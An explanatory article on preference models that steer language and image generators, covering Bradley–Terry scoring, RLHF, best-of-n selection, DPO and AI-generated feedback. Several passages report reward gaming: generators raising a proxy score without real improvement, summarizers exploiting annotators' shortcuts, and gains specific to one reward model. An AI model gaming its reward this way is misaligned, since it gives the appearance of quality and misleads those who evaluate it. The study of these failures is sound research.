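# Preference modelling for generative AI: how models of what users want steer language and image generators

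## What is a preference model, and why does a generator need one?

A preference model is a learned function that takes a prompt and an output made for it, such as a paragraph or a picture, and returns a number. Outputs that people tend to choose over the alternatives get higher numbers. Most papers call it a reward model. Developers of generative AI (systems that produce text or images on request) use preference models to steer them towards what users expect. They established the method on language models, and around 2023 researchers began to build general-purpose preference models for image generators.

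A generator, the model that produces the output, needs steering because it starts by imitating a very large collection of text or captioned pictures, and so picks up what is common there. That is often, but not always, what the writer of a prompt wants. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe this gap as a difference between two objectives, predicting the next piece of text on a web page and following a user's instructions helpfully and safely.

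*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example in text. Given the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was", Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large language model trained only by imitation, continued with George W. Bush's name and then drifted through the governorship of Florida, an executive order, a gambling law and a convention on plant varieties. Much web text reads this way. Tülu 3 405B, a model with further training that included preference data, answered the same prompt in two sentences, saying that Bush was president and that he served from January 2001 to January 2009. Preference data account for only part of the difference, since the further training also included worked examples of questions and answers.

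Image generators also tend to produce the usual case. Asked for a clock showing a particular time, they often produce a convincing clock with its hands at ten past ten, as in watch advertisements. Güzelant, Sunagad and colleagues (2026), in *Continuous Angular Control in Text-to-Image Generation via Geometric Token Encoding*, tested four generators released between 2022 and 2024. Fewer than 1% of the clocks had both hands within 6 degrees of the requested time. The researchers raised the share to between 63% and 78%, mainly by giving a generator the angles of the hands as numbers. The example shows that a generator's usual output can differ from what the user wants, but it doesn't show that a preference model would correct this.

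Other faults of image generators look more like matters of preference. In *ImageReward*, which introduced an early preference model for images, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023) linked four of these faults to the mismatch between training pictures and users' requests: wrong numbers or attributes of objects, distorted bodies, styles that most people dislike, and harmful content. They thought better architectures and imitation data alone would have trouble removing them.

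### How the models work

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software draws one token from that distribution, appends it to the text and runs the model again, repeating until it draws a token that marks the end. Training uses existing text. At each position, the training algorithm adjusts the model to give a higher probability to the token that came next. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, and it does not measure whether the answer is useful to anyone.

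A diffusion model makes an image by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. Coarse structure appears first and fine detail later. In training, a fixed procedure gradually turns real pictures into noise, and the model learns to reverse it (Lai, Song and colleagues, *The Principles of Diffusion Models*, 2025). In one common version, the training algorithm mixes a known noise pattern ε into a picture, and the model predicts the pattern from the mixture and the caption. The loss, the quantity that training reduces, is the squared difference between the true and predicted patterns. Flow-matching models, a close variant, learn a velocity, meaning the direction and speed at which to move a sample at each point between noise and picture. In both cases the loss measures resemblance to the training pictures, much as the language model's loss measures resemblance to the training text.

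Two further kinds of model connect words with pictures, and most image preference models start from one of them. CLIP, which OpenAI introduced in 2021, consists of a text encoder and an image encoder. Each turns its input into a vector, a list of numbers, in a shared space. Training on captioned pictures from the web pulls the vectors of a picture and its own caption together and pushes the vectors of mismatched pairs apart. Afterwards the inner product of two vectors indicates how well a text and a picture match. Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023), in *Pick-a-Pic*, write this score as

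s(x, y) = E_txt(x) · E_img(y) · T,

where x is the prompt, y the image, E_txt and E_img the two encoders, and T a learned scaling factor. They then trained the encoders further on people's choices between images, which turned a measure of matching into a preference model called PickScore.

A vision-language model is a language model that also takes images as input. Typically, an image encoder converts the image into a series of vectors, which the language model processes alongside the text tokens. The model can therefore describe an image, answer questions about it, or grade it and give reasons, whereas CLIP can only return a number.

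### Why people compare and do not grade

To record what people like, developers usually collect pairwise comparisons, in which a person sees two outputs for the same prompt and picks the better one or declares a tie. They do this rather than have people grade outputs, say from 1 to 5, because an average of such grades mixes differences in quality with differences in how people grade. *A practical guide and software for analysing pairwise comparison experiments* (2017) reports that participants use a rating scale differently from one another even after careful training, and that one participant may use it differently on another day.

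Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, measured how much more experts agree when they compare works than when they rate them. Fifteen experts, five for each of three genres, judged 150 Chinese paintings both ways on qualities such as brushwork and composition. Kendall's W, a measure of agreement that runs from 0 for none to 1 for identical rankings, was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings. The gap tended to be wider on the more subjective qualities. The experts had made far more comparisons than ratings (45,900 against 3,750), but comparisons still produced more agreement when the researchers equalised the numbers.

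A smaller experiment supports this. Minni, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments*, had eight people judge how well captions fitted images. On average, two participants' ratings correlated at 0.65, while two participants' choices between pairs agreed 95% of the time. Choosing was also faster than rating. However, correlation and agreement are different measures, and the pairs were easy to judge because most were about two points or more apart on a five-point scale. In practice, two outputs of the same generator are often much closer than that.

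Comparisons don't record absolute quality. A person who picks the better of two bad answers produces the same data as one who picks the better of two good ones. Zhao and colleagues recovered an absolute scale by adding ratings for the paintings on which the experts' grades agreed closely. Their work also suggests that vision-language models benefit from making comparisons. They had one such model, Qwen3-VL-8B, compare paintings in pairs, converted the outcomes into scores and trained the model on those scores. Its average rank correlation with the experts' scores rose from 0.504 to 0.709, though the training used no human labels.

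### From comparisons to scores: the Bradley–Terry model

Turning a pile of comparisons into scores is an old statistical problem. The usual solution is the Bradley–Terry model, whose history Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, trace to a 1928 paper on chess by Ernst Zermelo. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry found it again independently in 1952. Each item has a positive strength π, and A wins against B with probability π(A) / (π(A) + π(B)). If the score r is the logarithm of the strength, the rule becomes

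P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a large lead gives a probability close to 1.

In chess every player has a separate strength. A preference model replaces that list with a neural network that computes r from the prompt and the output, so it can score outputs that nobody has ever compared. Training adjusts the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For each comparison the loss is

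−log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)),

and the training algorithm lowers its average over the whole dataset. The formula is the same for text and for images. Xu and colleagues had annotators rank between four and nine images per prompt and broke each ranking into pairs, up to 36 of them for nine images. Ties fit in too: Kirstain and colleagues set the target probability to one half for each image, which pulls the two scores together.

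Suppose the network scores two answers 1.2 and 0.4. The difference is 0.8, so the predicted probability that the annotator chooses the first answer is σ(0.8) = 0.69. If the annotator does choose it, the loss is −log 0.69 = 0.37. The table shows three variations.

| Score of chosen output | Score of rejected output | Difference | Probability of this choice | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.69 | 0.37 |
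| 0.4 | 1.2 | −0.8 | 0.31 | 1.17 |
| 101.2 | 100.4 | 0.8 | 0.69 | 0.37 |
| 2.4 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 0.83 | 0.18 |

In the second row the annotator chose the answer with the lower score, and the loss is about three times as large. Training pushes the scores in proportion to one minus the predicted probability of the chosen answer. This difference is 0.31 for the expected choice and 0.69 for the surprising one.

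Adding 100 to both scores, as in the third row, doesn't change the predicted choices, because (r(A) + c) − (r(B) + c) = r(A) − r(B) for any constant c. The constant may differ from prompt to prompt, since annotators normally compare outputs for the same prompt. A score of 1.2 therefore has no meaning by itself, and a higher score on one prompt than on another need not indicate a better output. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a preference model as a proxy learned from comparisons and warns against treating it as an absolute measure. Doubling the scores, as in the last row, does change the predictions by making them more certain.

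The formula makes two assumptions. The first is that all value lies on a single scale. If people prefer A to B by odds of 2 to 1, and B to C by 3 to 1, then they must prefer A to C by 6 to 1, and any cycle in their choices (A over B, B over C, C over A) can only be due to chance. The second is that each judgment is independent of the others and its probability depends only on the two scores.

Real judgments violate both assumptions. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) states that preferences in practice are not always transitive and depend on more than score differences. Lambert points out that an annotator's preferences can shift over a long run of examples, although the training treats the examples as independent. Pooling judgments also hides disagreement between people. If half of the annotators favour a photograph over a painting by nine to one, and the other half favour the painting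 by nine to one, the pooled result is an even split. The two images get the same score, as they would if nobody had a preference.

The formula has lasted partly because, as *From Approximation to Emergence* argues, it makes training simple, since it amounts to logistic regression (a standard statistical technique) on score differences. It is also good enough for many uses. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun and Shen, 2024) argues that a preference model only has to put outputs in the right order, and that the exact scores matter less. The right order is clearly enough for picking the best of several outputs, but when a developer trains a generator on the scores, the sizes of the gaps between them can matter too.

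### Ratings for whole models

The same arithmetic can rank generators. In the Elo system, which Arpad Elo devised for chess, a player with rating R(A) has an expected result against a player with rating R(B) of

1 / (1 + 10^(−(R(A) − R(B)) / 400)).

This is the Bradley–Terry formula in different units. A player with a 100-point lead is expected to win 64% of the time, and the score difference of 0.8 from the example above equals about 139 points. After each game, the winner takes points from the loser, and takes more if the win was unexpected. The constant is again arbitrary, so only the gaps between ratings are meaningful.

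Arena, a public website formerly called Chatbot Arena, applies the idea to AI. Visitors see answers from two unnamed models and vote for one or for a tie, and the votes are used to rate each model. The ratings give the chance that one generator beats another, averaged over many prompts and voters. They don't show which of two particular outputs is better, which is what a preference model predicts. Ratings and preference models can be checked against each other. Kirstain and colleagues computed Elo ratings of image generators from users' choices and from those of several automatic scorers, then compared how closely the ratings agreed.

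### What users expect

Users have at least three kinds of expectations. Someone who asks for an image of a clock showing 3:40 on a nursery wall expects the hands to stand at 3:40, as the prompt says. They also expect a picture that most people would find well made, with no melted numerals. They may also have wanted a soft watercolour without saying so, in which case even a flawless photograph would disappoint them. Ouyang and colleagues draw a related distinction for text between explicit intentions, such as following the instruction, and implicit ones, such as staying truthful and avoiding harm.

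A preference model's single score combines qualities such as attractiveness and faithfulness to the prompt, in proportions that depend on who made the comparisons and what guidance they had. Xu and colleagues gave their annotators written advice on how to weigh conflicting qualities. Kirstain and colleagues noticed that PickScore often favoured more attractive images than CLIP did, sometimes even when those images were less faithful to the prompt. They also stressed that outside annotators do not know what idea the user started from. These annotators can judge an image against the prompt and their own taste, but they can only guess at the user's taste.

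Developers use the score in four main ways. They can rank several outputs for one prompt and show the user only the best. They can average the score over many prompts to evaluate a generator more cheaply than a panel of people could. They can filter training data by discarding low-scoring examples. They can also use the score as a training signal, with an algorithm changing the generator itself so that its outputs score higher. This last use carries the most risk, because a generator can learn to raise the score without pleasing anyone more. It also made preference models a standard part of building language models.

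## How did preference models come to steer language models?

Preference models first proved useful for training programs to control simulated robots and play video games through reinforcement learning. In this method, a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward and becomes more likely to repeat actions that led to a high reward. Normally a programmer has to supply a formula for the reward. That is easy for a game that keeps score, but nobody has a good formula for a backflip, even though most people can recognise one.

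In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues replaced the formula with a preference model. Contractors read a short description of the goal, then watched pairs of one- to two-second video clips and chose the better clip in each pair, taking three to five seconds on average. A neural network learned to predict these choices with the Bradley–Terry loss, scoring each clip by adding up the rewards it predicted for each moment. Meanwhile, a reinforcement learning algorithm trained the robot to collect more of the predicted reward, and the robot's latest attempts supplied new clips to compare.

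The researchers mostly tested the program on tasks whose true reward they knew but hid from it. On eight simulated robot tasks, 700 comparisons brought the program close to what ordinary reinforcement learning achieved with the true reward. Seven Atari games were harder. With 5,500 comparisons, the program beat ordinary reinforcement learning at the driving game Enduro, where people rewarded any progress towards overtaking another car. It never got past the first level of Q*bert, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. The program learned the backflip, which had no reward formula, with 900 comparisons and less than an hour of feedback.

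The timing of the comparisons also mattered. When the researchers collected them all at the start of training, the program later behaved in ways the comparisons had not covered, where the predicted reward was unreliable. In Pong, it sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so rallies went on indefinitely.

### From games to summaries

The experiments that followed, between 2019 and 2022, used language models far weaker than those of 2026, but later methods build on the same procedure. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained language models to continue a text in a cheerful or physically descriptive style, and got good results with 5,000 human comparisons. Summarization went less well, with models trained on 60,000 comparisons mostly copying whole sentences from the source. Annotators liked these summaries,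 but the researchers suspected that the annotators were relying on simple rules of thumb and that the models had learned to exploit this.

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) put much of their effort into guiding and checking the annotators. They wrote detailed instructions, answered questions in a shared chat room and kept checking whether the annotators' choices matched their own. They gathered 64,832 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts and trained a preference model on them. They then trained the generator to write summaries that the preference model scored highly.

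People preferred the resulting summaries from a generator with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) to the posters' own summaries 61% of the time. For a generator ten times larger, trained only to imitate the posters' summaries, the figure was 43%. Generators trained with the preference model wrote longer summaries, which accounted for some of the gain. After a correction for length, people still preferred the summaries of a 6.7-billion-parameter version about 65% of the time, roughly five points less than before.

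### The InstructGPT pipeline

Ouyang and colleagues extended the method from one task to almost anything a customer might ask a language model to do. They started from OpenAI's GPT-3 and called the result InstructGPT. Their procedure, usually known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), became standard.

The work began with a team of about 40 contractors writing demonstrations, which were good answers to prompts. Customers had submitted some of the prompts, and the contractors made up the rest. The researchers then trained GPT-3 to imitate these answers, using about 13,000 prompts. The resulting model responded to questions with answers, though not necessarily good ones, and all the later steps built on it.

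Next, the contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, and the researchers split each ranking into pairs. Pairs from the same ranking overlap because each answer appears in several of them. When the researchers shuffled all the pairs together, the preference model overfitted (memorised its training examples) after a single pass through the data. Keeping all the pairs for a prompt in one training step solved the problem and saved computation.

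The preference model was a language model with 6 billion parameters. The researchers took a model trained on the demonstrations, removed the last layer, which computes token probabilities, and had the network output a single number as a score. They then shifted all scores so that the contractors' demonstrations averaged zero. This shift does not affect the predicted choices.

The last stage was reinforcement learning on about 31,000 further prompts, without human labels. The generator writes an answer and the preference model scores it. Another network, the value function, estimates what score to expect. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) then makes the tokens of answers that score above this estimate more probable and those of answers that score below it less probable, while limiting how much a single update can change the generator. A KL penalty lowers the reward when the generator gives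 an answer a much higher probability than the starting model did.

Contractors preferred answers from the largest InstructGPT model, with 175 billion parameters, to GPT-3's answers 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples. They preferred even the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. On tasks such as summarising, where the answer should use only information from the input, InstructGPT's answers included made-up information in 21% of cases, compared with 41% for GPT-3. The training also made the model worse at some standard tests of reading and translation, but the researchers reversed most of this decline by mixing in some of the original training on web text.

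### Conversations and fresh comparisons

A few weeks later, researchers at Anthropic published a similar project on conversation, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022). Crowdworkers chatted with a 52-billion-parameter model and chose between two replies at every turn. Some asked for help and picked the more helpful reply, while others tried to provoke the model and picked the more harmful one. The first round produced 44,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 42,000 for harm. The project had no stage of human-written demonstrations.

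The harm data showed what to avoid but contained few examples of a skilful answer to a difficult request, because crowdworkers had always chosen the worse reply. Early versions of the assistant recommended therapy to users who expressed any displeasure.

Bai and colleagues also examined the problem seen in Pong. They split their comparisons into two halves, trained a preference model on each and trained a generator against only one of the two models. Both models' scores for the generator's answers rose together for about 150,000 training samples. After that, the model used in training gave higher scores than the other, so part of the apparent improvement was an error specific to that model. To address this, they retrained the preference model and the generator about once a week on comparisons between the newest generators' replies. In a controlled test with equal amounts of data, crowdworkers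 clearly preferred the assistant whose data included these fresh comparisons.

Better replies are also harder to tell apart. The final preference model predicted 74% of choices correctly on the earliest data and 67% on the newest.

### How often annotators agreed

Annotators often disagreed in all of these projects. Christiano and colleagues built this into their model by assuming that a person answers at random 10% of the time. The later projects directly measured how often annotators agreed, which would be half the time if two people chose at random.

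| Project | Who judged the same pairs | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues | An annotator and a researcher | 77% |
| Stiennon and colleagues | Two researchers | 73% |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Two annotators who supplied training data | 73% |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Two annotators who supplied none | 77% |
| Bai and colleagues | A crowdworker and a researcher | about 63% |

The low agreement rate in Anthropic's project fits its loose approach, in which crowdworkers used their own ideas of what was helpful and researchers did not filter them by agreement. But the rate also depends on how similar the outputs are. In a later summarization experiment in *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), volunteers agreed 65% of the time when both summaries came from well-performing generators and 87% when one came from a clearly worse generator.

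Disagreement among annotators limits how accurate any preference model can be. Suppose that annotators are interchangeable and that two of them agree 73% of the time. A perfect preference model, which always picks the more popular answer, would match a single annotator's choices between 73% of the time, if the pairs are a mixture of obvious choices and pairs that split annotators evenly, and 84% of the time, if every pair is equally hard. The preference models of Ouyang and colleagues reached 72% for annotators whose choices they had trained on and 70% for other annotators, so they had fairly little left to gain.

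### What the generator is trained to do

Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty has a precise goal. Write π(y|x) for the probability that the generator gives answer y to prompt x, and π_ref(y|x) for the same probability under the starting model. Training looks for the π that maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where r is the preference model's score, β sets the strength of the penalty, and E is the average over prompts and over the answers that π writes. The KL divergence is the average of log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) over the same answers. It is zero if the generator has not changed, and it grows as the generator concentrates on answers that used to be rare. With natural logarithms its unit is the nat.

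Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the generator from collapsing onto a single kind of answer, and it keeps answers close to those the preference model was trained on, where its scores are most reliable.

The best possible generator for this goal has an exact formula. For a single prompt, define

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) over all possible answers, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

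r(x, y) = β log(π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x).

Putting this expression for r into the goal, the π_ref terms cancel and leave

β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*).

The first term doesn't depend on the generator. The KL divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*. So π* is the optimum, usually written π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β).

Suppose β is 0.5 and there are only two possible answers, which have scores of 1 and 0 and a starting probability of 0.5 each. The weights are 0.5 · e² = 3.69 and 0.5 · e⁰ = 0.5. Dividing each by their sum gives probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12. The table compares this optimum with two alternatives.

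| Generator | Probability of the better answer | Expected score | KL divergence (nats) | Score minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Optimum | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.33 | 0.72 |
| Always gives the better answer | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.65 |

A weaker penalty of β = 0.1 would raise the better answer's probability above 0.999, and a stronger one of β = 2 would leave it at 0.62. The formula multiplies starting probabilities, so an answer the starting model would never give has probability zero at the optimum, however high its score. The demonstrations matter partly because they make good answers likely enough for reinforcement learning to find.

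The penalty can be very weak. Bai and colleagues set β to 0.001. The KL divergence from the starting model typically stayed below 100 nats, so the penalty took less than 0.1 off the score, and they thought it might be unnecessary. They also found that, for much of training, the gain in score was roughly proportional to the square root of the KL divergence, so doubling the gain required about four times the divergence.

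### Best-of-n selection

The simplest way to use a preference model is best-of-n selection, which shows the user only the highest-scoring of n answers and leaves the generator unchanged. Bai and colleagues used it, mostly with n = 16, to get better replies for their crowdworkers to compare.

Selection changes the distribution of the answers people see, so it has a KL cost too. Assume that no two answers have equal scores and that each single answer is rare. Let u be the share of the generator's possible answers that score below a given one. For an ordinary answer, every u between 0 and 1 is equally likely. The winner's u falls below some value only if all n answers fall below it, so the winner's u has probability density n · uⁿ⁻¹. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this density. For the winner, log u averages −1/n, which gives

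log n − (n − 1)/n.

For n = 16 this is 2.77 − 0.94 = 1.84 nats. The formula is an upper limit, because a generator that repeats itself leaves less to choose from. If it always writes the same answer, selection has no effect and the KL divergence is zero. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) shows that a simpler estimate, which is close to log n when answers are rare, overstates the divergence by (n − 1)/n.

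Selecting the best of n answers can't move the output far from the starting model, because the KL divergence between them grows only with the logarithm of n. In one set of experiments, Rafailov and colleagues trained generators with PPO to KL targets of up to 12 nats. A developer would need more than 400,000 answers per prompt to get that far by selection. Selection also multiplies the computation for every request by n, whereas training is done only once.

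Always choosing the highest-scoring answer does not reproduce the optimum π*, but a variant in *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) comes close. It draws one of the n answers at random, with probability proportional to exp(r/λ), where λ corresponds to β. If the scores r lie between 0 and 1, the KL divergence between π* and the variant's output distribution is at most sinh²(1/(2λ))/n. For λ = 0.5 and n = 16, this bound is about 0.09 nats, and doubling n halves it.

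### Direct preference optimisation

The full pipeline is complicated because PPO keeps several large networks in memory and has to generate new answers throughout training. Rafailov and colleagues developed direct preference optimisation (DPO), which skips both the separate preference model and the reinforcement learning.

They started from the rearranged formula for the optimum, r(x, y) = β log(π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x). It means that a generator and its starting model together imply a score for every answer. The obstacle is Z(x), a sum over every possible answer, which is far too large to compute. But the Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two scores. For a chosen answer y_w and a rejected answer y_l to the same prompt, that difference is

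[β log(π*(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)) + β log Z(x)] − [β log(π*(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)) + β log Z(x)].

Z(x) depends on the prompt and not on the answer, so the same term appears in both brackets and cancels. Replacing π* with the generator π that is in training, and putting the difference into the usual loss, gives

−log σ(β log(π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)) − β log(π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x))).

The earlier example confirms the cancellation. At the optimum, the two answers have probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12, so β log(π*/π_ref) is 0.28 for the better answer and −0.72 for the worse one. The original scores were 1 and 0. Both values are lower than the original scores by β log Z(x), which is 0.72, so the difference between them is still 1.

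Training with this loss resembles ordinary training on text. For each recorded comparison, the algorithm computes the probabilities of both answers under the generator and the starting model, then adjusts the generator to make the chosen answer more likely relative to the rejected one. It makes the largest adjustments for pairs that the implied scores rank in the wrong order. Rafailov and colleagues report that a version without this weighting can make the generator degenerate.

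### When DPO matches the full pipeline and when it trails

The first results favoured DPO. On summaries of Reddit posts, GPT-4 preferred DPO's output to the posters' own summaries about 61% of the time, against 57% for PPO. Human volunteers preferred DPO to PPO in 58% of direct comparisons. In a test on writing positive film reviews, where a classifier supplied the true reward, DPO reached a higher reward than PPO at every KL divergence. All of these models had 6 billion parameters or fewer.

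Later comparisons mostly favour methods that score new answers during training. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) compared many methods using the same software, data and family of models. At 1.5 billion parameters, a model trained with a form of reinforcement learning solved 58.0% of school maths problems, while one trained with DPO solved 49.1%. The software could check the answers, so this tested the training methods and not preference models. Li did not run reinforcement learning on the largest model, which had 7 billion parameters. Changing DPO's formula seems to matter less. None of 19 modified versions was significantly better than the original at 1.5 billion parameters. One of them, SimPO, was significantly worse at that size but scored higher than DPO at 7 billion.

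DPO normally learns from a fixed set of answers, while reinforcement learning keeps producing new ones. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of this difference separately from the choice of algorithm. They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on requests people had made to ChatGPT, using the same preference model to score answers throughout. DPO learned from the best and worst answer to each prompt, and they varied how often the latest version of the model being trained supplied new answers. They also tested GRPO, a relative of PPO that needs no value function because it compares each answer's score with the average for a group of answers to the same prompt.

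| Training | Source of the answers | Win rate on AlpacaEval, with GPT-4 judging |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 27.3% |
| DPO | Starting model only | 53.2% |
| DPO | Latest generator, refreshed every 10 steps | 81.6% |
| DPO | Latest generator, refreshed every step | 83.1% |
| GRPO | Latest generator, refreshed every step | 75.2% |

Fresh answers raised DPO's result by 30 points, to at least the level of reinforcement learning. The exact win rates should be read with some caution because a language model judged the answers, but the judge alone is unlikely to explain a gap this large. In this setting, DPO's weakness came from its old data, not its formula. But using fresh data requires a preference model again, because people can't label new answers every few steps.

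A separate preference model may also help because judging an answer is often easier than writing one. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, found this the best supported of several explanations they tested for why such a model helps even though it adds no information to the comparisons. When judging is easier, a simple preference model is easy to learn from the data, and reinforcement learning only has to search among generators that are best by some simple standard.

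Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, show that DPO and the full pipeline end up equally good with unlimited data and networks flexible enough to represent the right answer. With limited data, the preference model has the easier task because it only has to score finished answers. Under DPO, the generator has to express the same preferences through its probability for every token, so those probabilities must account for how well each possible continuation will turn out. For a simplified task with two-token answers, they prove that if only k of d features affect people's choices, the preference model's error after n comparisons can shrink roughly as k log d / n, while DPO's shrinks only as d / n. In small experiments with GPT-2, a separately trained preference model also ranked answers better than DPO's implied scores when comparisons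 were scarce.

The advantage reverses if the preference model is too weak. When Shi and colleagues froze most of the preference model's layers but trained the generator fully, DPO with fresh answers beat the full pipeline. They suggest that this explains DPO's early win over PPO, where the preference model was small and had little training. But in the film review test, DPO also beat a version of PPO that received the true reward, so PPO lost at least partly because reinforcement learning is hard to make work well.

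## What do language models learn from besides a single preference score?

DPO and the full pipeline both learn from records that show which answer a person preferred but not why. An annotator who rejects an answer for a wrong date produces the same data as one who rejects it for a rude tone. The finished preference model also outputs a score without an explanation. In *Omni-Reward*, Jin, Yuan and colleagues (2025) trained a single-score model for text, images, video and audio. It performed well, but they considered its scoring opaque and built a second model that also writes a critique.

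A single score can also reward the wrong qualities. Annotators often favour long, neatly formatted answers, or answers that agree with them, and a preference model trained on their choices learns the same bias. RM-Bench tests how style affects preference models by pairing a better answer with a worse one. In easy pairs the better answer has the more elaborate style, in normal pairs the styles match, and in hard pairs the worse answer has the more elaborate style. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) reports that a single-score model built on Google's language model Gemma 2 9B chose the better answer in 87.6% of easy pairs, 70.6% of normal pairs and only 42.4% of hard pairs, which is worse than chance. A debiasing method raised accuracy on hard pairs to 52.6% but lowered it on easy pairs to 82.0%.

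Better data can remove more of this bias. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained a single-score model with 8 billion parameters on 26 million filtered comparisons. It reached 86.5% on the hard pairs, compared with 54.0% for an older model with 70 billion parameters.

Votes are also a poor way to check facts, because they record what the annotator believed. Liu and colleagues tested this by having annotators re-examine existing comparisons under three conditions and retraining a preference model on the results. When annotators had only the conversation and the two answers, the model's average benchmark score rose by 0.4 points. With notes on the type of task and on what a good answer needed, it rose by 1.1 points. When they could also use search engines, run code and consult AI assistants, it rose by 3.2 points. The retrained model still can't look anything up when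 it scores a new answer.

Developers have responded by adding other kinds of feedback, which come from language models, written criteria and ordinary programs.

### Comparisons made by a language model

The simplest change is to replace the human annotator with a language model. In this method, called reinforcement learning from AI feedback, the language model compares pairs of answers, and developers train a preference model on its choices (Wu, 2025, *Sailing by the Stars*). The rest of the pipeline stays the same.

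Written principles tell the labelling model what to look for. Anthropic introduced the best-known version in 2022 under the name constitutional AI. People write a short list of principles, for example that the less harmful answer is better. For each comparison, the software picks one principle and puts it into a prompt with the user's request and two answers, marked A and B. The labelling model then gives a probability to each letter, and these probabilities become the training target. If they are 0.8 and 0.2, the loss for the pair is

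−0.8 · log σ(r(A) − r(B)) − 0.2 · log σ(r(B) − r(A)),

which is lowest when the preference model gives A an 80% chance of winning. Anthropic used this method for harmlessness and kept human comparisons for helpfulness.

Anyone can read the principles, and developers can change one and relabel the data without hiring annotators, but the labelling model's own errors and biases enter the data. Wu cites research in which AI feedback worked about as well as human feedback. Liu and colleagues got less encouraging results when they filtered existing comparisons. Filtering by language models alone improved the preference model by 0.1 points, which may be noise, while human filtering improved it by 2.3. The language models did 0.9 points better when their prompts included similar comparisons that people had already labelled. In the large-scale stage of their project, Liu and colleagues used this mixed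 approach only where their own preference model disagreed with the recorded choice. Their language models, from 2025, were weaker than those of late 2026, so the gap between model and human filtering may have narrowed since.

### Preference models that reason before they judge

A reasoning preference model is a language model that takes a prompt and two answers, writes a critique of the answers and then picks the better one. Writing the critique lets it reason in steps before it chooses. For example, it can solve a maths problem itself before comparing two solutions, whereas a single-score model has to produce its number in one pass through the network. Developers usually train reasoning preference models by reinforcement learning, rewarding choices that match the recorded preference.

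This reward is a weak check on the critique. Only two verdicts are possible, so, as Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, point out, a poor critique can easily end in the right one, and training then reinforces it. Their remedy uses 12,000 comparisons for which people had written critiques. From these, a helper model learns to list the key points that a critique of a given pair should cover. Another checks whether the critique gets each point right, misses it or misstates it. If the numbers of such points are m, u and e, the quality of the critique is

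q = 2m / (2m + u + 2e).

A critique with three points right, one missing and one misstated has a quality of 6/9, or 0.67. The reward is 0 for a wrong verdict and 1 + λq for a right one, where q is the critique's quality and λ sets how much it counts. The method improved results on all seven benchmarks that Li and colleagues tried, with models of 4 and 12 billion parameters. It needs the helper models only during training.

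Reasoning helps a judge most when one answer is objectively correct and the judge can work out which. JudgeBench is a set of difficult answer pairs of this kind, and the table shows how often several judges chose the correct answer, as reported by Liu and colleagues. GPT-4o and o3-mini are general OpenAI models, and o3-mini reasons at length before answering.

| Judge | Knowledge | Reasoning | Maths | Coding | Average |
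|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50.6% | 54.1% | 75.0% | 59.5% | 59.8% |
| o3-mini, low effort | 63.0% | 69.4% | 83.4% | 83.3% | 74.8% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 67.5% | 89.8% | 87.5% | 100% | 86.2% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 8B, single score | 76.6% | 75.5% | 89.3% | 78.6% | 80.0% |

The same model gained 11 points on average from reasoning for longer, mostly on reasoning and coding tasks. It gained much less on knowledge, since reasoning can't supply facts the judge never learned, and the single-score model did better there.

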